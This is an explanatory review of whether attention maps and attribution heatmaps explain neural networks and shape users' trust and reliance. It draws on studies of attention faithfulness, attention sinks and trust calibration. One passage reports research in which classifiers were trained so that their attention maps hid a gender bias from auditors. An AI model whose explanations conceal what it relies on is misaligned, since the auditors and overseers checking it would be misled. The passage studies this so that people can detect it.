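# Do attention maps make people trust and rely on neural networks?

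## What attention maps, trust and reliance are

An attention map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that a neural network supposedly based its output on. On a film review, it shades some words darker than others, as in an example from *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). On a photograph, it colours some regions brightly and leaves the rest dim. Researchers and developers offer these maps as explanations, hoping that seeing them will make people trust the network more and use it more.

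It is hard to test whether attention maps make people trust and rely on neural networks without first defining these terms. People use "attention map" for pictures calculated in quite different ways, and researchers have measured "trust" and "reliance" in ways that sometimes barely overlap.

### Why people call a deep network a black box

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next layer, and the last layer produces a score for every possible answer. Training sets the multipliers automatically, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs match the known answers on a large set of examples.

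An engineer can print out every one of these numbers, but they do not divide into steps that a person would recognise as reasons. An old rule-based program for diagnosis might contain the line "fever and cough: suspect flu", which a doctor can agree or disagree with. A deep network (one with many layers) contains no such line. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) attributes the difficulty to this lack of parts that make sense on their own, and mentions image networks more than 200 layers deep. Deep networks are called "black boxes" because a user sees what goes in and what comes out, but not why one led to the other.

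*Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the field by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), distinguishes between global and local explanations of such a model. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, while a local one concerns a single decision. Attention maps are mostly used as local explanations, for example of how the model classified one review or photograph, or why it gave a particular answer.

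### How attention works

Attention is a mechanism in many neural networks, and its name is a metaphor. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* because earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. The new network kept a separate vector for every source word. For each word of the translation, it combined those vectors in proportions, called attention weights, that it calculated for that word.

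They also drew a grid with the English words along one side and the French words along the other, in which a lighter square means a larger weight. This may be the simplest kind of attention map. When the model translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both English words to produce "l'". That makes sense, because the choice between "le", "la" and "l'" depends on the noun. Such intuitive examples probably helped make these maps popular.

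*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version of attention in use today, along with the transformer, the design behind current language models. The network uses the vector at each position to compute three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The rest of the calculation has three steps.

1. Scores. To update one position, the network compares its query with the key of every input by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides each sum by the square root of the number of entries, which keeps the scores from growing too large. A high score means a close match.
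2. Softmax. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
3. Weighted sum. The network multiplies each input's value by its weight and adds everything together.

With s₁ to sₙ for the scores and v₁ to vₙ for the values, the weight αᵢ of input i and the output are:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here exp(s) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Adding 1 to an input's score therefore multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7.

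Suppose a network reads the words "this dull film" and has to judge the review. With made-up numbers, and a single number for each value, the calculation might run like this:

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| dull | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 |
| film | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.00 |

The output is 0.80, and "dull" contributes more than 90% of it. But an attention map of this calculation would show "this" as the darkest word by a wide margin, because the map displays the column of weights, while the output is the sum of the last column.

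In a real network, each value is a vector (of 64 numbers in the model that Vaswani and colleagues trained), and its geometric length takes the place of the 0.1 and the 3. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds 2.0 to the output, twice as much as a full weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

This happens in working models too. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured attention weights and vector lengths in BERT, an early transformer for language. Punctuation marks and the markers that separate passages received very large weights but added little to the output, because their vectors were short. For the separators, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). For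 ordinary words the correlation was close to zero, so their weights are at least not systematically misleading in this way.

### Which weights end up in the picture

A transformer has many sets of attention weights. It is a stack of layers, and each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel. These are called heads, and each has its own queries, keys and values. The 2017 translation model had 8 heads in every attention layer, with 6 layers to read the source sentence and 6 to write the translation. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total.

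Each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens (words or pieces of words). Kobayashi and colleagues gave BERT passages that averaged 122 tokens, so its 144 heads computed about 2.1 million weights (144 × 122 × 122) for a passage of that length. A map that shades each token once shows only 122 numbers, so someone has to decide which heads and layers to show, or how to average them.

The choice of layer can change what the map shows. In a German-to-English translator that Kobayashi and colleagues examined, when the network had just written "a" and was about to write "student", the early layers put their weight on "ein" and the later layers put theirs on "Schüler". Both maps are correct, but a user who saw only one would get a different idea of what the network was doing than a user who saw only the other. In the later layers, the vector at each position is also already a mixture of several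 words, because attention mixes them, so a dark patch over "dull" may not stand for that word alone.

Researchers who work with images have to make the same choices. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They averaged the weights over all heads and all the words of the question. To decide which region of an image to enlarge, they used a map from two layers, which were near the middle of the network in most of their models. Other choices would also have been reasonable.

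Averaging also doesn't fix the problem with "this dull film", which occurs on a large scale in current models. Softmax forces the weights to add up to one even when no input is relevant to the query, so the surplus weight tends to go to a few uninformative tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in widely used language models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the value vector at that position is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

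*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) proposes a measure that multiplies the attention weight by the relative length of the value vector and by how closely that vector points in the direction of the output. Direction matters because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the first token dominates the map of attention weights but nearly vanishes from the map of contributions.

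The mismatch is just as large for images. In four of the ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. The most-attended spot never fell on the object the question was about. After the researchers removed the sinks, it fell on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model, while accuracy changed by at most three points. Readers can't ignore sinks in every model, though. In the Gemma-4 models, the sinks carried values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output.

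### Heatmaps that use no attention weights

An attribution heatmap looks much like an attention map, but it estimates how much each part of the input mattered to the output without relying on the attention mechanism. It therefore also works for networks that have no such mechanism. Five attribution methods often appear in studies with human participants.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced Class Activation Mapping, or CAM. It applies to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image some visual pattern occurs. To compute the score for a class such as "dog", the network averages each grid, multiplies the averages by learned weights and adds up the results. CAM multiplies the grids themselves by the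 same weights and adds them up to produce a heatmap for "dog".

CAM works only for networks that end in this way. Grad-CAM removes this restriction by using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one number in the network or its input changes slightly. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the "dog" score over that grid's numbers, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for some common networks, and software then stretches it to cover the image.

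A map of the score's gradient with respect to each pixel looks speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) add random noise to many copies of the image, compute a gradient map for each copy and average the maps. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the model's score backward from the output through the network until every pixel has a share of it, as Akula and Zhu (2022) describe it in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. It aims to capture a pixel's overall importance, which a gradient can miss. Once a feature has pushed a score as high as it will go, a tiny change to that feature doesn't change the score, even if the score depends heavily on that feature.

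LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the inside of the model. It greys out patches of an image, or drops words from a text, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, in which the copies closest to the original count most. The patches or words with the largest weights make up the explanation.

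Many authors also call these pictures attention maps. Akula and Zhu use the name for the output of all five methods, although their main experiment uses VGG-16, a convolutional network with no attention mechanism. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, made heatmaps with Grad-CAM and told participants that the maps indicated the AI's attention. Zhang and colleagues use the term for the actual attention weights. "Saliency map" is looser and can cover both kinds of map. Smilkov and colleagues note that authors use it alongside "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map" without much consistency.

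Confusing attention weights with attribution heatmaps affects how far the evidence applies. Akula and Zhu start from a finding about attention weights in language models, but their experiment uses attribution heatmaps over photographs of birds. Their result may well be right for those heatmaps, but it doesn't show that people would respond the same way to real attention weights, or that weights and heatmaps would mark the same parts of the image.

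### Faithful and plausible explanations

A man turns down a dinner invitation because he cannot stand the host, and says he has a cold. His explanation is plausible, since anyone would accept it, but it is not faithful, because the cold had nothing to do with his decision.

Explanations of models can be judged on faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Researchers can check faithfulness by changing the model or its input and measuring what else changes, but they have to ask people to check plausibility. A heatmap that highlights the dog in a photograph is plausible, and it would be just as plausible if the network had based its prediction on the grass.

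An explanation can also look absurd and be right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier (a support vector machine, which is not a neural network) to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages it had not been trained on. LIME singled out words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group, so the explanation had exposed a real flaw in the classifier.

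SmoothGrad shows how easily plausibility and faithfulness get mixed up. Smilkov and colleagues accept that the speckles in a plain gradient map could be accurate, because a network may depend on pixels scattered across the image. They suspect that the speckles are mostly meaningless local fluctuations, and smoothing does produce maps that look better to people. However, they had no known correct answer to compare the maps with, so they judged them by eye, which tests plausibility. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights themselves are faithful.

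### Trust and reliance

A driver in an unfamiliar city is following a navigation app to the station. Her trust is her attitude towards the app. She expects it to get her there, though she cannot be sure. Her reliance is what she does, such as turning left when the app shows a left turn.

Trust in a model is a person's attitude that the model will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. This follows Lee and See's 2004 definition, which Maehigashi and colleagues adopt. Reliance is acting on the model's output, for instance by adopting its answer. People usually rely on models they trust, but not always. A lost driver may follow a navigation app she distrusts because she has no other guide, and a taxi driver may ignore one he trusts because he knows a quicker way. A trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of what people will do, and a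 record of what they did is weak evidence of whether they trust the model.

Reliance can help or harm a person. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, as when a driver turns into a flooded street because a navigation app showed a left turn.

Ribeiro and colleagues divide trust differently. A person may trust a single prediction enough to act on it, or may trust a model to behave reasonably once it is in general use. In their example, a doctor's software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can weigh these against her own knowledge and accept or reject the diagnosis without deciding whether to trust the software in general.

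Definitions of reliance vary more than definitions of trust. Maehigashi and colleagues use "reliance" only for delegation, in which the participant sees an image, decides whether to hand the case over to the AI, and only then sees the AI's answer and the heatmap. In the other version of their experiment, the participant sees the answer and the heatmap first and then accepts or rejects the answer, which the researchers call compliance. Both are reliance in the ordinary sense of acting on the model's output, but in the delegation version a heatmap can only influence later cases, because the participant sees it after deciding.

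Akula and Zhu's definitions are much further from ordinary usage. Their participants guess whether the model will be right about each image. "Justified positive trust" is the percentage of the model's correct answers that the participant expected to be correct, and "justified negative trust" is the percentage of its errors that the participant expected to be errors. "Reliance" is proportional to the sum of the two. This tests how well participants predict the model's failures, but they never have to act on its answers, so a participant could score perfectly and still refuse to use the model.

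## Why attention maps are expected to raise trust

Attention maps give people some view into a black box, and many researchers assume that this view makes people trust and rely on a model more. Akula and Zhu stated the assumption in roughly those words in 2022 to test it. The assumption grew over several years after attention was invented, as researchers took the maps from translation to photographs and then to medicine. They usually offered examples and accuracy figures as support, rather than tests on users.

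### From translation to medicine

Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a translation network to help it handle long sentences, and the maps were a by-product. Trained on sentences of up to 50 words, their network scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while a similar network without attention scored 17.82. They called the maps an intuitive way to inspect which source words the network had matched with which translated words, and they printed four. One shows the network translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", with the large weights running backwards across the phrase, as French word order requires. Anyone who knows both languages can check such a map because they already know which words correspond.

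In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied attention to photographs. Their network writes a caption one word at a time, and for each word it computes weights over a 14 by 14 grid of locations in the picture. The researchers enlarged and blurred this grid of weights and laid it over the photograph. They wrote that the maps added "an extra layer of interpretability" and suggested that, when a caption was wrong, the map could give an idea of why. This is close to a claim about trust, since a user who can see why a model fails might learn when to doubt it.

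Xu and colleagues' evidence was a set of example pictures in which the bright regions matched human intuition. That makes the maps plausible, but not necessarily faithful. The maps also depended on the network's design. After adding a learned number that scales the output of the attention step, Xu and colleagues noticed that the weights fell more heavily on objects.

In medicine, *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model that predicts heart failure from a patient's past visits. It was designed to combine the accuracy of a neural network with the clarity of simpler methods. Given one patient who later developed heart failure and one who did not, both RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network (one that reads the visits in order) rank the first as higher risk about 87% of the time. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, does so 79% of the time.

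RETAIN computes one attention weight for each visit and a second set of weights for the numbers that describe the visit. Choi and colleagues wrote that the visit weights alone show which visit influenced the prediction "but not why". To find how much a single diagnosis contributed, they scaled its effect on the score by the second set of weights, then multiplied the result by the visit weight. The "this dull film" example needed the same correction.

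Choi and colleagues worked through one patient's record to show that doctors could interpret the model. Old skin problems contributed little to the prediction, and recent heart problems contributed a lot. When the researchers reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell from 25% to 9%. When they instead added two drugs for an irregular heartbeat, it fell from 25% to 22%. The model's behaviour made medical sense for this patient, but they didn't test whether doctors who saw these contributions would trust the model or make better use of it.

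In the same year, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made trust an official goal. Its call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asked for systems that people could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The intended user was someone who depends on an AI system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate. The programme covered many kinds of explanation, not just attention maps.

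Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe how explanations affect trust. An explanation shapes the user's mental model, her idea of how the system works and when it fails. The mental model affects how well she does her task, and all of these influence her trust in the system, which may or may not be appropriate. Gunning and Aha also insisted that the value of an explanation can't be measured automatically. Developers had to run experiments with people, including a condition in which users worked with the same system without explanations.

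Papers on medical images have often given trust as a goal without running experiments to test it. In *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology*, Watanabe, Ketabi and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify chest X-rays and produce heatmaps resembling a radiologist's gaze. They wrote that such explanations can increase the trust of clinicians and patients, but acknowledged that they had not assessed explainability quantitatively. They call some of their heatmaps attention maps, but these came from gradients and from a part of the network trained to generate them, not from attention weights. A map that imitates a radiologist's gaze will probably look right to a radiologist, whether or not the network's diagnosis depended on the regions it marks.

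The claim was still appearing in April 2026, this time about real attention weights. Shivahare, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *An advanced hybrid deep learning framework for high-precision brain tumor detection*, built a network that sorts MRI scans into three types of brain tumour. Under the heading "Model interpretability and trust", they state that the attention map lets doctors trust the model's decisions and verify that it is focusing on the correct regions. They support this with one figure, in which the bright areas lie over tumours, but report no test in which a doctor looked at a map. Their other evidence is about accuracy, and the numbers differ within the paper. The headline figure is 98.4%, the average over repeated runs is 97.2%, and the table of individual results shows 807 correct answers out of 840, or 96.1%.

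Some researchers have tested heatmaps on people. Selvaraju and colleagues did so when they introduced Grad-CAM, and others have since run studies with clinical staff.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning has five steps:

1. The map is faithful: it marks what the prediction depended on.
2. The user reads the map correctly.
3. She can then predict better when the model will be right.
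4. Her trust in the model rises.
5. She relies on it more.

Imagine a radiologist who uses a model like the one that Shivahare and colleagues built, and sees a heatmap over each scan.

Faithfulness is the only step researchers can check without her. This step assumes that a bright region contributed more to the output than a dim one. Attention sinks are one exception. If the map is wrong about the model, she can draw correct conclusions about the model from it only by chance.

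A bright patch over a tumour shows where the model found something that mattered to its output, but not what it found or whether that counted for or against the diagnosis. A radiologist may easily fill in the rest herself and conclude that the model noticed the same ragged edge she did. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Gaole He (2025) found that some explanations can give people an illusion of explanatory depth, in which they believe they understand a system better than they do, and that this can lead them to over-rely on it. His experiments used other kinds of explanation, such as analogies and chat interfaces, but a heatmap leaves at least as much for the user to fill in.

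Even a faithful map, read correctly, helps a user predict the model's mistakes only if the maps look different when the model is wrong. In the test by Shivahare and colleagues, every scan showed a tumour, and in all 33 errors the model mistook one type of tumour for another. If the maps marked the tumour in those cases too, they would have looked as reassuring as they did in the 807 cases the model got right. Such a map could reveal that a model relied on a label in the corner of the scan, but not that it used the right part of the scan and still misclassified the tumour.

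The user also needs some idea of what good reasoning would look like. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) compares this to trusting a doctor who backs up her claims with respectable studies. The patient doesn't need to understand the studies, but he must know that they are respectable. A radiologist can judge a heatmap of a brain scan because she knows where a tumour should be, but her patient probably can't, however clear the heatmap is.

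Whether attention maps raise a user's trust depends on what she learns from them. If the maps show that the model keeps relying on the edge of the image, she understands the model better and should trust it less. When LIME showed that a classifier of religious messages depended on the word "Posting", the explanation worked because it gave people a reason to distrust the classifier. The usual claim that maps raise trust depends on an unstated assumption that the model is good.

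The last step, from trust to reliance, holds only if trust alone determines what she does. But she may be short of time, or hospital rules may require her to follow the model or to ignore it. Her view of her own competence also matters. According to He, people may over-rely on an AI system when they misjudge its competence, and under-rely on it when they misjudge their own.

A map can also raise trust without any of the first three steps, just by looking scientific. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) cites an experiment in which even randomly generated heatmaps increased people's trust. A rise in trust or reliance is therefore not enough to show that the argument is correct. Researchers would also have to show that the rise happened because people understood the model better.

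### More trust, better-placed trust and better decisions

"Attention maps improve trust" could mean that people trust the model more, that they trust it when they should, or that they make better decisions with it. People who make the claim often treat these as the same, although a map could have any one of these effects without the others.

A developer who wants to sell a product may be content if people trust it more, but for users it matters whether that trust is deserved. Lee and See (2004) called trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much use it where they shouldn't, and those who trust it too little don't use it where it would help.

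Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model better or worse would change how much people trust it. In their example, a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. She will often be right, because well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But her trust is unwarranted, because she would trust the model just as much if someone secretly damaged it and left the interface alone.

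An attention map could work the same way as the polished interface. Someone who trusts any model that comes with a coloured map, and happens to be using a good one, has roughly the right amount of trust for the wrong reason. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes a similar distinction, noting that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, although warranted trust will mostly be appropriate.

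Jacovi and colleagues describe a general experiment for testing how much of people's trust in a model is warranted. Researchers measure trust, change the model's real quality, for instance by handicapping it, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. To test attention maps, researchers could show people the maps of a good network and of a deliberately damaged one. If people trusted both equally, their trust would not depend on the network's quality, as with the polished interface.

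They also argue that people always trust a model to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The radiologist might reasonably trust the tumour model to find a tumour but not to name its type. A heatmap is much better evidence that the model can find a tumour than that it can name the type, and asking whether she "trusts the model" doesn't distinguish between the two.

Trust in a model can be warranted even when people can't see how it works. People trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses, and they can trust a model for the same reason if someone has tested it on cases like their own. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust, and use "intrinsic trust" for trust that comes from understanding the model's reasoning. Attention maps are meant to build intrinsic trust, which is most useful when the model has no track record, or when its record is good overall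 but the user needs to decide whether to trust its output for a particular patient.

Jacovi and colleagues therefore revise the usual claim to say that explanations should make a model more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy model or increase distrust in an untrustworthy one. DARPA's original phrase "appropriately trust" was compatible with this. But a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, omits "appropriately" and summarises the goal as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

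### A worked example

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers on 100 scans and is right on 80 of them. A doctor sees each answer and either follows or overrules it. Since there are only two answers, she is right whenever she follows a right answer or overrules a wrong one. The table shows how she does with this model and with one that is right on only 40 scans.

| Model right on | Right answers she follows | Wrong answers she follows | Answers followed in total | Her right decisions |
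|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70% | 70% | 70 | 56 + 6 = 62 |
| 80 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 72 + 2 = 74 |
| 80 | 80% | 30% | 70 | 64 + 14 = 78 |
| 40 | 70% | 70% | 70 | 28 + 18 = 46 |
| 40 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 36 + 6 = 42 |

At first she can't tell good advice from bad, so she follows 70% of each and makes 62 right decisions. If a map only makes her more trusting, and she follows 90% of each, she makes 74 right decisions. Her decisions improve even though she is no better at spotting errors.

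Now suppose the map helps her tell right answers from wrong ones, so she follows 80% of the right ones and only 30% of the wrong ones. She gets 78 right. She still follows 70 answers in total, so a study that measured only how often she followed the model would show no effect from the map.

With the worse model, the same increase in trust, from 70% to 90%, leaves her with four fewer right decisions. In general, if she can't tell good advice from bad, each extra percentage point of reliance changes her score by (R − W)/100, where R is the number of right answers the model gives and W is the number of wrong ones. For yes-or-no questions, relying on the model more, even blindly, therefore raises her score whenever the model is right more than half the time.

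Following every answer of the better model can even work better than judging each one. She would get 80 right by following them all, but she gets 78 by being selective, because she overrules 14 wrong answers and 16 right ones. To beat the model, she has to overrule more wrong answers than right ones, which is hard when the model gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones. This may partly explain why, as He reports, people working with an AI system often do worse than the system alone. Better-placed trust is an improvement on the first row of the table, but it doesn't guarantee that the person does better than the model alone.

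The example gives all errors equal weight, but in a hospital a missed tumour may do far more harm than a false alarm. Peters and colleagues say more generally that the context determines whether trusting too much or too little does more damage. They also doubt that anyone could reach the ideal of following every right answer and no wrong one, since a person who could always tell them apart would hardly need the model.

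### Why measures of trust can disagree

Researchers usually measure trust by giving people a questionnaire, asking them to predict the model's behavior, or recording whether they follow its advice. These measures can give opposite results for the same person. If the doctor has the worse model, which is right on 40 scans, and a map lets her identify exactly those 40, she predicts the model perfectly and gets full marks for both trust and reliance on Akula and Zhu's measure. On a questionnaire, she would probably say that the model can't be trusted. She follows only 40% of its advice, yet makes all 100 decisions correctly.

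Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, which Peters and colleagues note also depends on personality, prior knowledge and the situation. They add that people may trust and distrust the same system at once. The radiologist, for example, might trust the model about where the tumour is but distrust it about what type it is. A single scale from low to high trust can't record both, and only 14% of studies on appropriate trust also measure distrust.

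Jacovi and colleagues have a more basic objection to many questionnaires. Trust requires risk, and a participant who already knows the answer risks nothing by agreeing with a model. They examined a collection of language datasets used to study explanations, and only two or three had both a task laborious enough for people to depend on the model and mistakes serious enough to matter.

Asking users to predict what a model will do is a good test of whether they understand something about it. Jacovi and colleagues describe anticipating a model's behavior as the purpose of trust, but not as proof that trust exists. People can trust a model they can't predict at all.

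How often people follow a model's advice is the measure closest to what happens in practice, but the total can mislead. In the table, a doctor who can't spot errors and one who often can both follow 70 answers, so researchers need to count right and wrong advice separately. Even then, they can't tell why someone followed a wrong answer. She may have missed the error, or had doubts and gone along with the model anyway.

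Peters and colleagues tried to detect such doubts by measuring people's own visual attention. They showed students simple shapes with labels that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them wrong, and used a rapid timing task to estimate how much the students could take in. Wrong labels reduced this capacity, but the researchers found no sign that the reduction helped students judge whether the labels were correct.

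## Tests on models: does the map show what the prediction depended on?

To test whether an attention map shows what a prediction depended on, researchers change the attention weights, or remove the words with the largest weights, and measure how much the model's output changes. If it barely changes, the output depended little on the words the map highlights.

The best-known tests of this kind, from 2019, used small networks that read text. They started a dispute over whether attention is an explanation at all.

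### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks to classify texts, answer questions about a passage and judge whether one sentence follows from another. The texts included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. Their main networks were BiLSTMs, which read a text forwards and backwards, so the vector for each word also carries information about the words around it. An attention layer then combines these vectors.

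If attention weights measure importance, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with two others, the gradient of the output with respect to each word and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They ranked the words by each measure and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed. Tau is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

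For film reviews, attention and gradients had an average tau of 0.37, meaning they ranked about 68% of word pairs in the same order, where guessing would give 50%. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, tau was only about 0.1. Attention agreed no better with the effect of deleting words. Gradients and deletions agreed with each other more closely than attention agreed with either, on every task but one.

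Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. One reviewer had written "what a waste of time", and the network gave the review a clearly negative score of 0.01. Its map marked "waste". But the researchers found a very different set of weights that marked "was" and also produced a score of 0.01. When they shuffled the original weights at random, the score typically changed by 0.006.

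They found such alternatives by automatically searching, for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In many cases the new weights differed from the original ones almost as much as two sets of weights can.

The formula for attention suggests how this can happen. If reading back and forth has spread the information so evenly that every word has nearly the same vector v, the output is approximately α₁v + α₂v + … + αₙv, which equals v whatever the weights are, because they add up to one. Results from a simpler network fit this account. It processed each word separately before the attention layer, and its tau for film reviews was about 0.65. Bibal and colleagues also describe a 2020 study in which Mohankumar and colleagues trained networks to keep the vectors more distinct, and the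 attention weights became more faithful.

Attention maps did better when the task was to recognise diabetes from a discharge summary. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights did change its prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis. A user therefore has more reason to believe a map when a few words can determine the answer than when the evidence is scattered through a long text.

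They also acknowledged weaknesses in their tests. Gradients and deletions are not definitive measures of what a prediction depended on either, and long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers tau. The trained network might also never compute the alternative weights by itself.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter built their reply on that last weakness. They accepted the evidence on correlations, but objected that a network learns to compute its attention weights as it learns everything else. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, without producing a network that would generate the misleading maps itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention could offer one explanation among several, so a second map doesn't make the first one false.

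They ran four tests of their own on the yes-or-no classification tasks, again with BiLSTMs.

They first checked whether the networks needed attention at all by replacing the learned weights with equal ones. On two tasks with news articles and online posts, performance fell by less than one point out of 100. They set these tasks aside because an attention map explains little about a network that does almost as well without attention.

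Next they trained the same network eight times from different random starting values, to see how much the attention weights varied from this alone. For single sentences from film reviews, the weights varied surprisingly little. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, so it means less that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those patients.

For the other two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained an adversary, a complete network that imitates the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. They then gave various sets of weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation, and measured which set helped it most. The table gives the results as F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a classifier misses positive cases or raises false alarms.

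| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, BiLSTM's weights | Simple classifier, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

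The BiLSTM's weights improved the simple classifier's score on every task and nearly doubled it on diabetes. The adversary's weights were much less useful on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns real information about which words matter, and that an adversary can't easily fake it.

That is a good argument against calling the weights arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are faithful. A word can be useful for the task even if this particular network didn't rely on it. The adversary for full film reviews was a real network that made almost the same predictions as the original, with an F1 of 0.905. Its weights were 0.615 away from the original's, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. A user who saw both maps would therefore see different explanations for nearly identical predictions.

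Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such results should worry anyone who wants the one true account of how a network links its input to its output. They argue that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a faithful explanation or a plausible one. The existence of other maps is no objection if a plausible explanation is enough, but it is not enough for someone deciding whether to trust a model.

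In a 2020 study summarised by Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a gender bias and penalised them for putting attention on words such as pronouns. The classifiers kept using those words, but the words disappeared from the attention maps, so an auditor who checked the maps for bias would have missed it.

Later work also weakened the point both sides had accepted. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues compared several established attribution methods in 2021 and found that they agreed only slightly with one another. So if attention disagrees with another method, that is weak evidence against attention in particular. The tests that intervene on the network are more informative.

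### Removing what the map marks

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They ignored the steps before the attention layer and checked only whether the largest weights mark the vectors that matter most to the steps after it. Their networks sorted questions by topic and reviews by star rating. To remove a word or sentence, the researchers set its weight to zero, scaled up the other weights to add up to one again, and reran the last step.

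Removing the item with the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the vast majority of cases the network's decision stayed the same, even in networks that typically weighed ten sentences or fewer. This is partly because the text is redundant. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough for the network to reach the same decision.

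Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention often beat a random order, but in every network whose word vectors carried information from neighbouring words, ranking by gradient was better. It needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Where each vector represented a single word, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace found with their simpler network.

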